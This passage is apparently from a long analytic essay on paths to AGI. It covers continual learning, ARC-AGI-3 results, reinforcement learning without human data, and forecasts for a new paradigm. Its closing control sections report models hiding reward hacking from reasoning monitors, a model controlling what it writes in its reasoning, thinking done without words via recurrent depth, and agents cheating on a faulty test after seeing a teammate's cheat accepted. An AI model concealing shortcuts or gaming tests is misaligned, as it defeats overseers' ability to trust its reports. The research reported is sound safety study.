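Newer methods aim to turn a single document into a change in weights. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, uses a second network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the language model. The extra weights are two thin matrices, B and A, which the model adds to an existing matrix W:

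W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain about 66,000, or 0.4% as many. W stays frozen, so removing BA restores the old model exactly, which limits the damage from a bad update. But a system that learned for years would have to combine thousands of these additions, and if they interfered with one another, catastrophic forgetting would return.

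Developers also lack a reliable way to turn a week of an agent's work into good training examples. The record contains mistakes, lucky successes and private information, and often doesn't show whether the work turned out well. Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years. That forecast looks reasonable given how far Cursor's suggestions are from what a new employee learns in six months, though automated AI research could shorten the timeline.

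### Sample efficiency and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

Language models need far more data than people to become competent. By the age of 13, a child has typically heard or read about 100 million words. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as much, and newer models use more. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the child also learns from sight and touch and inherits a brain shaped by evolution, and because Chinchilla learned more law and chemistry than any child does.

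Poor sample efficiency in pretraining also matters less than it seems, since a company pays for pretraining once and every copy of the model benefits. An agent in a new job mainly needs the finished model to learn unfamiliar things quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability in game-like environments.

In 2026 the scores went from almost nothing to almost perfect.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Test conditions |
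|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | ARC Prize's private test set |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | ARC Prize's private test set |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official set-up |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official set-up |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own set-up, with better memory |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Official set-up |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | ARC Prize's test using OpenAI's memory features |

The two lowest scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which found that the models often understood what a single action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported the 30.2% score in July. The Decoder gives the previous record as 7.8% and reports that OpenAI then showed GPT-5.6 Sol could reach 38.3% if it kept its earlier reasoning.

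People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with the median player among those who completed each level, based on tests with about 500 members of the public. At its highest effort setting and with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. The original baseline was the second-best player, which was a higher standard, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it rewarded luck.

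Astra cost much more than the human participants. Its best run cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they finished, so the same money would have paid for more than a thousand completed games.

Astra's two scores bear on the argument about notes and frozen weights. In the official set-up, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's features, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and a condensed record of long sessions. This better memory raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9% without changing its weights. Astra also invented a shorthand for each game, with symbols for the objects, the rules and its plans, and kept using it as it played. Byrnes doubts that a model can invent notation and then build on it, and this is a small example of one doing so, although the games rely on simple ideas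 about objects and space that Astra already had.

Agents that do change their weights have had weaker results so far. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one that carries learned weights from game to game and scored 63.1% in May on the public games, which anyone can study in advance. That score isn't directly comparable with those of the leading language models, which were still close to zero on the private set at the time. A program scored 95.3% on the same public games after ARC Prize built in as much human knowledge as it could.

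ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra an AGI. The environments follow fixed rules, have definite goals and are small enough for a model to keep everything important in its context. But in the biologist's lab, methods change, some goals are vague, and an assistant might need to remember in November why a batch of slides went wrong in March.

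## Can an agent learn general intelligence without human data?

GPT-6 Astra had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before it played its first ARC-AGI-3 game. On the strongest RL-first view, an agent could match and then surpass it without any of that writing. Agents have already learned a wide range of skills purely from their own experience, but people built their environments and specified their goals. Most of the systems that came closer to doing ordinary work started from human data.

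### Finding the first reward

Suppose an agent must pass through twenty rooms, each with ten doors. In each room, one door leads forward and the other nine lead back to the start. The only reward is behind the right door in the last room. If the agent gets twenty choices per attempt, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences and only one works. An agent that tried a million random sequences a second would need about three million years on average to find it, and would learn nothing until then.

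If someone put a small reward in every room, the agent would need at most ten tries to find each door, or 200 in all. An intrinsic reward has much the same effect without anyone having to place rewards along the route. The agent gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places, such as 1/√n on its nth visit to a room, so a first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Entering the second room earns a larger bonus than returning to the start again, so the agent learns which door to take from the first room and continues its search from the second.

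The bonus works because there are only twenty rooms. If every door led to a different room, there would be 10²⁰ rooms at the far end of the building, nearly all new to the agent, and the bonus wouldn't help it choose between them. A bonus for surprise can also trap an agent in front of a television showing static, because the agent can never learn to predict the next frame.

Human data shortens the search in another way. If a pretrained model picks the right door half the time, about one attempt in a million reaches the reward, and the same computer would find the reward in about a second.

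### Agents that grew up in XLand

AlphaZero avoided the exploration problem because one side usually wins a game of self-play, but most tasks have no opponent. DeepMind tried to make rewards reachable in a wider range of tasks in XLand, a simulated 3D world of colored spheres, cubes and pyramids. Goals in XLand combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. An agent receives a reward of 1 at each moment when it meets its goal and 0 otherwise.

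Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, used a curriculum that changed with the agent. Their system tried the agent on each proposed task ten times. It kept the task only if the agent did better than a player acting at random but hadn't mastered it yet. Early in training, they also changed the reward to

|rₜ − rₜ₋₁|,

where rₜ is the ordinary reward at time t. An agent whose goal is to hold the purple sphere now gets 1 for picking it up, nothing for continuing to hold it, and 1 again for putting it down. It is in effect playing against itself, and it learns to change things instead of standing still. After 16 billion steps, agents trained with these methods earned some reward on 84% of test tasks, although a single moment of success was enough to count. Agents trained without them learned nothing useful.

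In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added hidden rules to XLand. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. Their agent, AdA, played each task several times in a row and kept its memory between tries, so it could experiment first and then use what it had found. It trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play.

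They then gave AdA and a group of human players 30 new hand-designed tasks. AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as the humans did. The humans complained of lag, so their final scores may understate their ability, but the speed of AdA's improvement is impressive for an agent that had never watched a person do anything. Bauer and colleagues also found that a large network learned poorly from scratch but did much better if it first copied a smaller agent that had itself learned from scratch. An RL-first developer could therefore get some of the benefits of pretraining without human data.

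AdA's weights don't change during a test. It adapts in its memory, much as a language model adapts in its context, so it isn't the lifelong learner that Sutton wants. It also failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. This situation almost never comes up in XLand. XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but they all use the same few shapes and kinds of rule, so an agent could master every one without encountering a price or a deadline.

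### Why Go has a simulator and the economy doesn't

A Go simulator can reproduce the real game exactly by tracking 361 points and applying a short list of rules, but nobody can write down the rules of an economy. A simulated shop would have to predict how customers react to an offer they have never seen, how competitors respond, and how both behave once they learn that an AI sets the prices.

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that AI has advanced so unevenly because developers can simulate some tasks better than others. A program or a formal proof works the same way in training as it does in use, so practice transfers. But almost every office job involves other people, whom developers can't simulate well.

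Developers could have a language model play a customer, which may give the agent useful practice. But the customer's behavior would come from human text, so the agent would still be learning from human data, through its environment. This conflicts with Ineffable Intelligence's aim of building a world where an agent learns without human knowledge. The company will probably need more human data the more closely that world resembles human life.

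Agents could also learn in the real economy. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) favor commercial marketplaces, where an agent can find out whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. Both work at Alibaba, which runs such marketplaces. They admit that current marketplaces are hard for agents to use because search results get shuffled and stock figures go out of date. If each step works 90% of the time, a six-step purchase succeeds on the first attempt only 53% of the time.

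Speed is a bigger problem. If a purchase takes three weeks from search to delivery, an agent making 1,000 purchases at a time would see about 17,000 results a year. AlphaZero got millions of results in a few hours, and its mistakes cost no money.

### Minecraft with and without human players

Danijar Hafner and colleagues have trained agents to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft both with and without human data. Finding diamonds takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and requires collecting materials and making a series of tools.

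In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained their Dreamer 3 agent to play Minecraft without human data. The agent learned a world model from its own play, then practiced in situations the model predicted. They report that every training run found diamonds, each using one graphics chip for nine days. An earlier OpenAI agent that began by imitating people needed 720 chips for the same length of time.

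Dreamer 3 did have some help. It received a reward at each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, like the rewards in the twenty rooms, and the list reflects what people know about the game. It could also craft tools with single commands, and blocks broke faster than usual. In the normal game, a player has to hold a button for hundreds of steps to break some blocks. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would hold it for 200 steps in a row about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts.

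Dreamer 4 used raw mouse and keyboard actions without those simplifications, but it learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors and never played the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a simulator to predict the next video frames from the previous ones and the player's actions. They used an ordinary mix of footage because extra clips of successful play would have made the simulator predict success too often. Next, they trained the agent to imitate the players and to predict rewards from events marked in the recordings. Finally, the agent improved by reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

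In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated human players made the pickaxe 11% of the time. So practice in a learned simulator can make an agent perform much better than imitation alone, even when the simulator was trained on recordings of human play.

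Most of those recordings didn't need to include the players' actions. When the simulator had actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, one measure of accuracy showed 85% of the benefit of having actions for every hour, and another showed 100%. This matters because the internet has a lot of video, but very little of it comes with a record of the actions. The result helps the RL-first route only if its supporters are willing to use human video.

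The simulator's memory covers 9.6 seconds, so the scene may change if a player looks away for longer. That was enough for people to complete 14 of 16 small tasks inside it, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier simulator. But simulating a company would require keeping track of promises for months.

### From a simulation to a real robot

A simulator predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action, and Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines the simulation-to-reality gap as the difference between that prediction and what really happens. Suppose a wheeled robot moves at 2 meters per second and has to stop 5 centimeters from a shelf. Its stopping distance is

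v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed, μ is the friction between wheels and floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. If the simulator sets μ at 0.6, the robot learns to brake 34 centimeters before it needs to stop. If the real floor has a μ of 0.5, it needs 41 centimeters and hits the shelf.

Developers can vary the simulated friction during training so that the robot learns to cope with many floors. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, while an ordinary program chose the moves. The skill transferred to the real hand, but far less reliably than a factory would need. The hand solved the cube 60% of the time after a medium scramble and 20% of the time after the hardest scramble.

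Walking transfers from simulation to the real world better than hammering does. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and Lee reports that the real robot then walked without any adjustments. He explains that the floor stays put while a hammer shifts in the hand, so small errors in simulated friction matter much more for hammering. His example doesn't quite support this. In a 2017 experiment, a hand that learned only by trial and error gripped a hammer awkwardly, and human demonstrations improved its grip. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, so the awkward grip is evidence of how much demonstrations help, and real friction would have been a further difficulty.

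*From Simulation to Reality*, a thesis on robot learning, reports a similar case in which two robot hands could learn to play the piano from sheet music once an expert had marked which finger should play each note. The reward alone, which presumably depended on pressing the right keys, hadn't been enough.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that robots will be trained in the same way as language models, first by imitation on as much human data as possible and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. Vedder's best evidence is GPT-6 Astra, which can control robots on basic tasks without extra training. Its pretraining included first-person video and recordings of people operating robots remotely.

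Sutton and Silver could accept much of this. Vedder thinks imitation won't make robots reliable, because people can't keep correcting them on every new task. He thinks the last big research problem is getting reinforcement learning to work. Robotics also has no equivalent of the internet's text. If human data runs out much sooner for robots, they have to learn more from experience.

Vedder wants to build simulations from real places. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes this as turning one physical task into many controllable worlds. Lorica's *I changed my mind about world models* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of work. AI is starting to do some of that work. O'Shei's *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (2026) describes research in which coding agents set up the simulations and wrote the rewards for tasks such as dropping a syringe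 into a disposal box. The robots needed no human demonstrations, but the coding agents were language models trained on human text, so the method still depended on human data.

### Who decides what counts as success?

XLand's designers could write each goal as an exact condition on the positions of objects, but nobody can do that for a goal like "run this clinic well". Silver and Sutton propose using grounded rewards, such as exam results or the strength of a material, and letting the user guide how the agent combines them.

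Learning then happens at two levels. Suppose a fitness agent's reward is

a × (steps walked) + b × (hours slept).

The agent makes thousands of decisions to increase this number. Every week the user reports how satisfied they are, and a slower process adjusts a and b. If the user is exhausted, b goes up.

Weekly reports give the system 52 numbers a year, which is enough to adjust two weights but not to choose among thousands of possible signals. The reward would have to start from a good guess about what people want, and the easiest way to get one is from a model trained on human writing. Pooling reports from many users would help only where they want roughly the same thing.

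Some signals also change too little in response to the agent's actions. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on global warming could use carbon dioxide measurements as its reward. But a plan that kept a million tons of carbon dioxide out of the air would lower the concentration by about a ten-thousandth of a part per million, while the seasons move it by several parts per million every year. The agent couldn't tell from that reward whether the plan had worked. Their other science example, the strength of a new material, is much better because a laboratory can measure it directly. Any of these signals could also lead to reward hacking.

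Silver and Sutton allow an agent's experience to include people. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. On this reading, they object to copying human answers and to having experts judge actions in advance, but an agent that learns from how people react is still learning from experience.

### What human data contributed to the best-known systems

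| System | Human data it learned from | Other human help |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | The exact rules of each game |
| AdA | None | A simulated world and its goals |
| Dreamer 3, in Minecraft | None | 12 milestone rewards and simplified actions |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 games of StarCraft II | The game and its win condition |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Trillions of tokens of text | Problems with answers a program can check |
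| AlphaProof | Pretraining text and about 100,000 proofs | A proof checker and about a million problems |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of Minecraft | Events marked in the recordings |

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build an economy and an army at the same time. The benefit of a player's first decisions may not appear until a battle many minutes later, which makes exploration difficult. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating games from the top 22% of players. DeepMind also gave it a summary of the first 20 buildings and units in each game, so that it learned many different openings. *TStarBot-X* (2020) presents another StarCraft II agent that also started from human games, about 310,000 of them.

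Imitation of human games took AlphaStar to Gold, the third of the game's seven leagues. Reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8% of ranked players, with each agent playing up to 200 years of game time, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020). An RL-first supporter can reasonably say that most of its skill came from experience and that human games only saved time. OpenAI's Dota 2 system supports this view, since it learned a long and complicated team game entirely by playing itself and beat the world champions in 2019. But it needed about 45,000 years of play, and people had designed extra rewards for things like collecting gold.

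DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason using rewards alone, but started from a base model whose pretraining text must have contained many worked solutions. The model had probably already been trained on similar reasoning before it received any rewards. It also mixed languages in its answers, so DeepSeek went back to written examples to make the final model readable. R1-Zero is strong evidence that developers can skip one kind of human data, but it tells us almost nothing about whether they can skip pretraining.

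AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for each human proof it started with, which looks better for the RL-first route. But The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* explains that AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's algorithm with a pretrained language model. People had also written the roughly one million problems it practiced on, which another model translated into formal statements. The small human share could still have been essential, just as a model that picks the right door half the time can solve the twenty rooms and one that picks at random can't.

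An RL-first developer could reply that a proof-finding agent might start with trivial theorems and set itself harder ones, much as XLand's curriculum did for its agents. AlphaProof's results don't rule this out. But the agent would have to decide which of infinitely many true statements were worth proving, and AlphaProof relied on people for that judgment.

If starting from scratch turns out to be impractical, Ineffable Intelligence would have to change its plan. Oak Lab, whose founders accept pretraining, wouldn't.

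### Learning a language from experience

AlphaZero, AdA and Dreamer 3 are among the strongest examples of learning without human data, but none of them learned a human language. AdA, for example, received its goals in an artificial code rather than in English. Most definitions of AGI would exclude an agent that can't use human language, however quickly it adapts.

An agent could in principle learn English by talking to people, which Silver and Sutton would count as experience. But if it needed about as much language as Chinchilla was trained on, it would have to hear roughly a trillion words. At 150 words a minute, that would take about 12,700 years. A company that could hold 100,000 conversations at once would finish in less than seven weeks, but it would first have to recruit enough people to keep those conversations going day and night with an agent that couldn't yet reply.

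## How soon could a new paradigm arrive?

Several groups looking for an alternative to language models still need an idea that nobody has had. Oak Lab needs a way for agents to find good abstractions for themselves, and researchers building brain-like AGI need to discover the cortex's learning algorithm. If those ideas take 40 years to find, language model developers will have that long to reach AGI first.

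Many people who think language models can't reach AGI conclude that it is a long way off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how long we should expect to wait for one.

### Estimating the wait from the age of the last discovery

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the next idea as important should be about nine years away. Modern deep learning dates from around 2010, so an idea as important as that should take about 16 years.

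The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose the last discovery was t years ago, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between that discovery and the next. If a fraction f of the gap has passed, the whole gap lasts t/f years and the remaining wait is t/f − t. The wait is longer than x years only if f is less than t/(t + x). Since every value of f from 0 to 1 is equally likely,

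P(wait > x) = t/(t + x).

This probability is one half when x = t and three quarters when x = t/3, so there is a 25% chance that the wait is shorter than a third of t. A third of t is three years for an idea like the transformer and a little over five for one like deep learning. The table applies the same formula to two other landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Last comparable discovery | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
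|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander points out that many people expect language models to take about three to five years to reach AGI. That is a good answer to anyone sure that a new paradigm is decades away. But the formula gives a 25% chance that the next idea like the transformer takes more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. Alexander treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound because he expects research to speed up.

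A moonshot's chances also depend on how long language models take to reach AGI. By the formula, an idea like the transformer has a 25% chance of arriving first if language models need three more years, and a 53% chance if they need ten.

### Which discovery, and who is looking for the next one?

The choice of row affects the result more than anything else, and it depends on how different AGI has to be from today's systems. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. That rules out the last row. LeCun's plan keeps deep learning and changes what the network predicts, so the transformer seems the right comparison. Someone who thinks deep learning must be replaced should expect a longer wait.

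Hindsight also affects the list. In 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate between languages, and few people would have ranked it with deep learning. The next landmark could already be published but unrecognized. The list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, although researchers popularized backpropagation in 1986 and still use it to train nearly every network. The later entries are much closer together, which could mean that progress is speeding up or that recent advances look bigger now than they will in 30 years.

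Even if the estimate is correct, it only covers when the next big idea will arrive, and that idea may not be the one AGI needs. If there is a 50% chance that it is, the chance of the needed idea arriving next, and within three years, falls from 25% to about 13%.

New ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Alexander replies that growing fields attract more researchers, which has kept the time between advances roughly constant. If the next idea takes ten times as much work as the last and ten times as many people are looking for it, the wait is the same.

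However, he also argues that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving, which weakens his reply. If the field grows tenfold while the share of researchers working on alternatives falls from 50% to 5%, the number of people looking for a new paradigm stays the same. If the idea is ten times harder to find, they will then take ten times as long to find it.

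### A late discovery could still move fast

Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 1* that nobody knows when the next paradigm will arrive. He won't rule out 2030, because it took only five years to get from the first large language models to GPT-4. That included the time spent building huge data centers and training thousands of specialists, neither of which he thinks a brain-like system would need. He also won't rule out 2050, since hard problems can stay unsolved for a long time.

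He thinks that after the discovery, getting from a seemingly irrelevant algorithm to superintelligence would require little further research and take two years at most. At the low end, a single training run might be enough, taking no more than a week.

The history of board games only partly supports his view. AlphaZero's rise took hours, but it followed decades of work on chess and Go programs. A commenter on his post notes that those programs took many years to get from ordinary human play to champion level.

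Some skeptics think the missing idea is much further off. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023) gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years. TsviBT mainly doubts whether current methods can produce new concepts. An AI that invented many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians would count against this view, as would one that matched language models with 1/300 of the training data.

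Vladimir Nesov replied that we can expect advances without knowing what they will be. Each new model gives researchers new parts to experiment with, and they can find simple, useful combinations by intuition before anyone has a theory. We should conclude that the next step needs deeper understanding only after many such experiments have failed. Nesov said the odds of AGI should fall if a year or two passed without a significant breakthrough. Reasoning models arrived the next year, so his argument has held up well. TsviBT's test for new concepts is still fair, because OpenAI's famous proofs relied heavily on concepts people had invented.

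If nobody can date an idea that hasn't occurred to anyone, nobody can be confident that it belongs in the 2050s either.

### Could language models find the next paradigm?

Byrnes, who sees language models as ordinary research tools, doubts it. In 2025, he cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize, but AI helped to prove it in November 2026. However, mathematicians had stated that problem precisely in advance, which nobody can do for the next paradigm.

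#### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which is one part of what researchers call taste. It uses eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data. The model being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code, so that a model can't do well just because it programs well. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computation on a single H100 chip.

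Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best human attempt on each problem was the baseline. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20 hours to reach the same score, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

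The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' results, grew more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. The two measures can differ because progress on a problem often flattens out. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining 2%, a model only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time. The quality of the final result is probably the better guide to a new paradigm, because a new paradigm would matter mainly if it could go further than the old one.

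Jaffe and Sherburn then had a Claude model judge the originality of 540 of the models' submissions. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined published methods, and some changed part of a method. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature. But none of the human submissions did either, so the test doesn't show that models are less inventive than people. With 40 hours, one chip and a clear target, a sensible researcher would combine methods that already work.

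The problems also came with a reliable way to score progress, which a new paradigm might lack for years. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The best human experts also measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Early evidence for an unfamiliar idea is often small and noisy, so rarely repeating experiments could matter a lot.

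#### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025, asked them for proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of these with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but did much worse at anticipating the concrete approaches. This is a useful test of ordinary research judgment, but it would penalize a truly original proposal for differing from everyone else's work.

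Anthropic asked models to choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for a coin toss. This result and METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful suggest that models are still worse at choosing a research direction than at pursuing one.

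#### The speed-up inside Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

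The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

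Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to have roughly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

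Cotra also estimates how much more work the researchers must be getting done for the overall pace of progress to double. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they have to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally in finding them, and computing power stays the same, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to rise four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

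None of this shows that a model has produced an idea as important as the transformer. Anthropic could double its pace solely by improving language models, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where models are strongest.

But AI could help a new paradigm arrive sooner without inventing it. If a brain-like algorithm took 30 person-years to develop, a team of five would need six years, or about seven months if AI made them ten times as productive. The team would also need few chips, so it might avoid the shortage of computing power for experiments that Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks could still slow automated research. Higher productivity wouldn't help a team that has no idea what to build, though, and nobody knows whether coding agents would help as much with an unfamiliar design as they do with language models.

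### What rich companies do to a new idea

The language model industry could make a new paradigm spread much faster once it exists. Alexander notes that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, and says that companies spent most of that time scaling up. They have now built the data centers. A company with 100,000 H100 chips would need about six days to give a new design as much computation as GPT-4 received. It could also supply experienced engineers, coding agents and thousands of training environments.

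This works best for ideas that resemble existing ones. Developers have spent years fitting chips and software to networks that process huge batches of data at once, and an agent that updates its weights after every experience would run on them much less efficiently. Extra chips also can't speed up a robot that has to learn in the real world. Some algorithms only show their advantage in very large runs, so developers could drop a good idea because it failed every small test.

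The same companies make it harder for a new idea to get started. Byrnes points out that the next paradigm will have trouble attracting attention or money until it can do something language models can't, and language models can do more every month. Talented researchers also have strong reasons to take well-paid jobs improving products that already work.

Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle than talent for the big companies. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that gave a tenth of its computation to moonshots would be about 17 days behind in the effective compute it had left for other work. The full delay would be somewhat longer, because the company would also run fewer experiments on language models. Google DeepMind's even split between scaling and innovation may help moonshots less than it seems, since much of that innovation could be improvements to language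 models.

Alexander expects that if language models stop improving, the companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and then progress will continue. That seems too optimistic for the moonshots we know about. OaK has no reliable way to choose subproblems, JEPA robots still struggle with boxes, and nobody knows the algorithm of the cortex. A stall would also frighten investors, so the companies might run short of money just when they needed to try something new.

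## Which route would be hardest to control if it succeeded?

If a new paradigm went from discovery to AGI within months, its builders would have little time to study the system's behavior before it became too capable to stop. Language model developers have had years to study weaker versions of their systems, and their models start with a great deal of knowledge about what people care about. The LLM-first route therefore starts in the best position on control, but results from 2026 suggest that its advantage is shrinking.

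### What human text gives a language model

Steven Byrnes is pessimistic about controlling AGI in general, but he thinks pretraining is fairly safe. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he explains that pretraining turns observations directly into behavior. A model that reads many conversations where people apologize for their mistakes will apologize for its own. An agent that learned only from reward could watch the same people and learn that humans apologize, without starting to apologize itself.

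Byrnes gives the example of seeing someone in line for ice cream. You learn that standing in line gets you ice cream, but this gives you a reason to join only if you already want some. Most people also feel some pull to do what others do, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. A language model copies people without needing such a drive. Because kindness in human writing is rarely part of a scheme, Byrnes thinks we can take a chatbot's kindness more or less at face value, apart from oddities such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules).

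Developers can also give a language model instructions in ordinary English and expect it to understand that "improve my fitness" doesn't include kidnapping the user. Reasoning models work through problems in words, which a person or another model can check for signs of cheating.

Developers can easily spoil the evidence that a model's written reasoning provides. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

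If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the model was cheating much less. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably responsible. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

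After the accident, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning remained useful. But developers who want to keep it useful can't train the model to stop writing things that worry them.

The reasoning may become harder to read for other reasons. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test didn't exist yet. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth runs its internal numbers through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more of its thinking without words.

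### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models may have picked up some human weaknesses along with human concepts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it, so an honest agent had to report the fault or accept the failure. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone, but 94% of them cheated when a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

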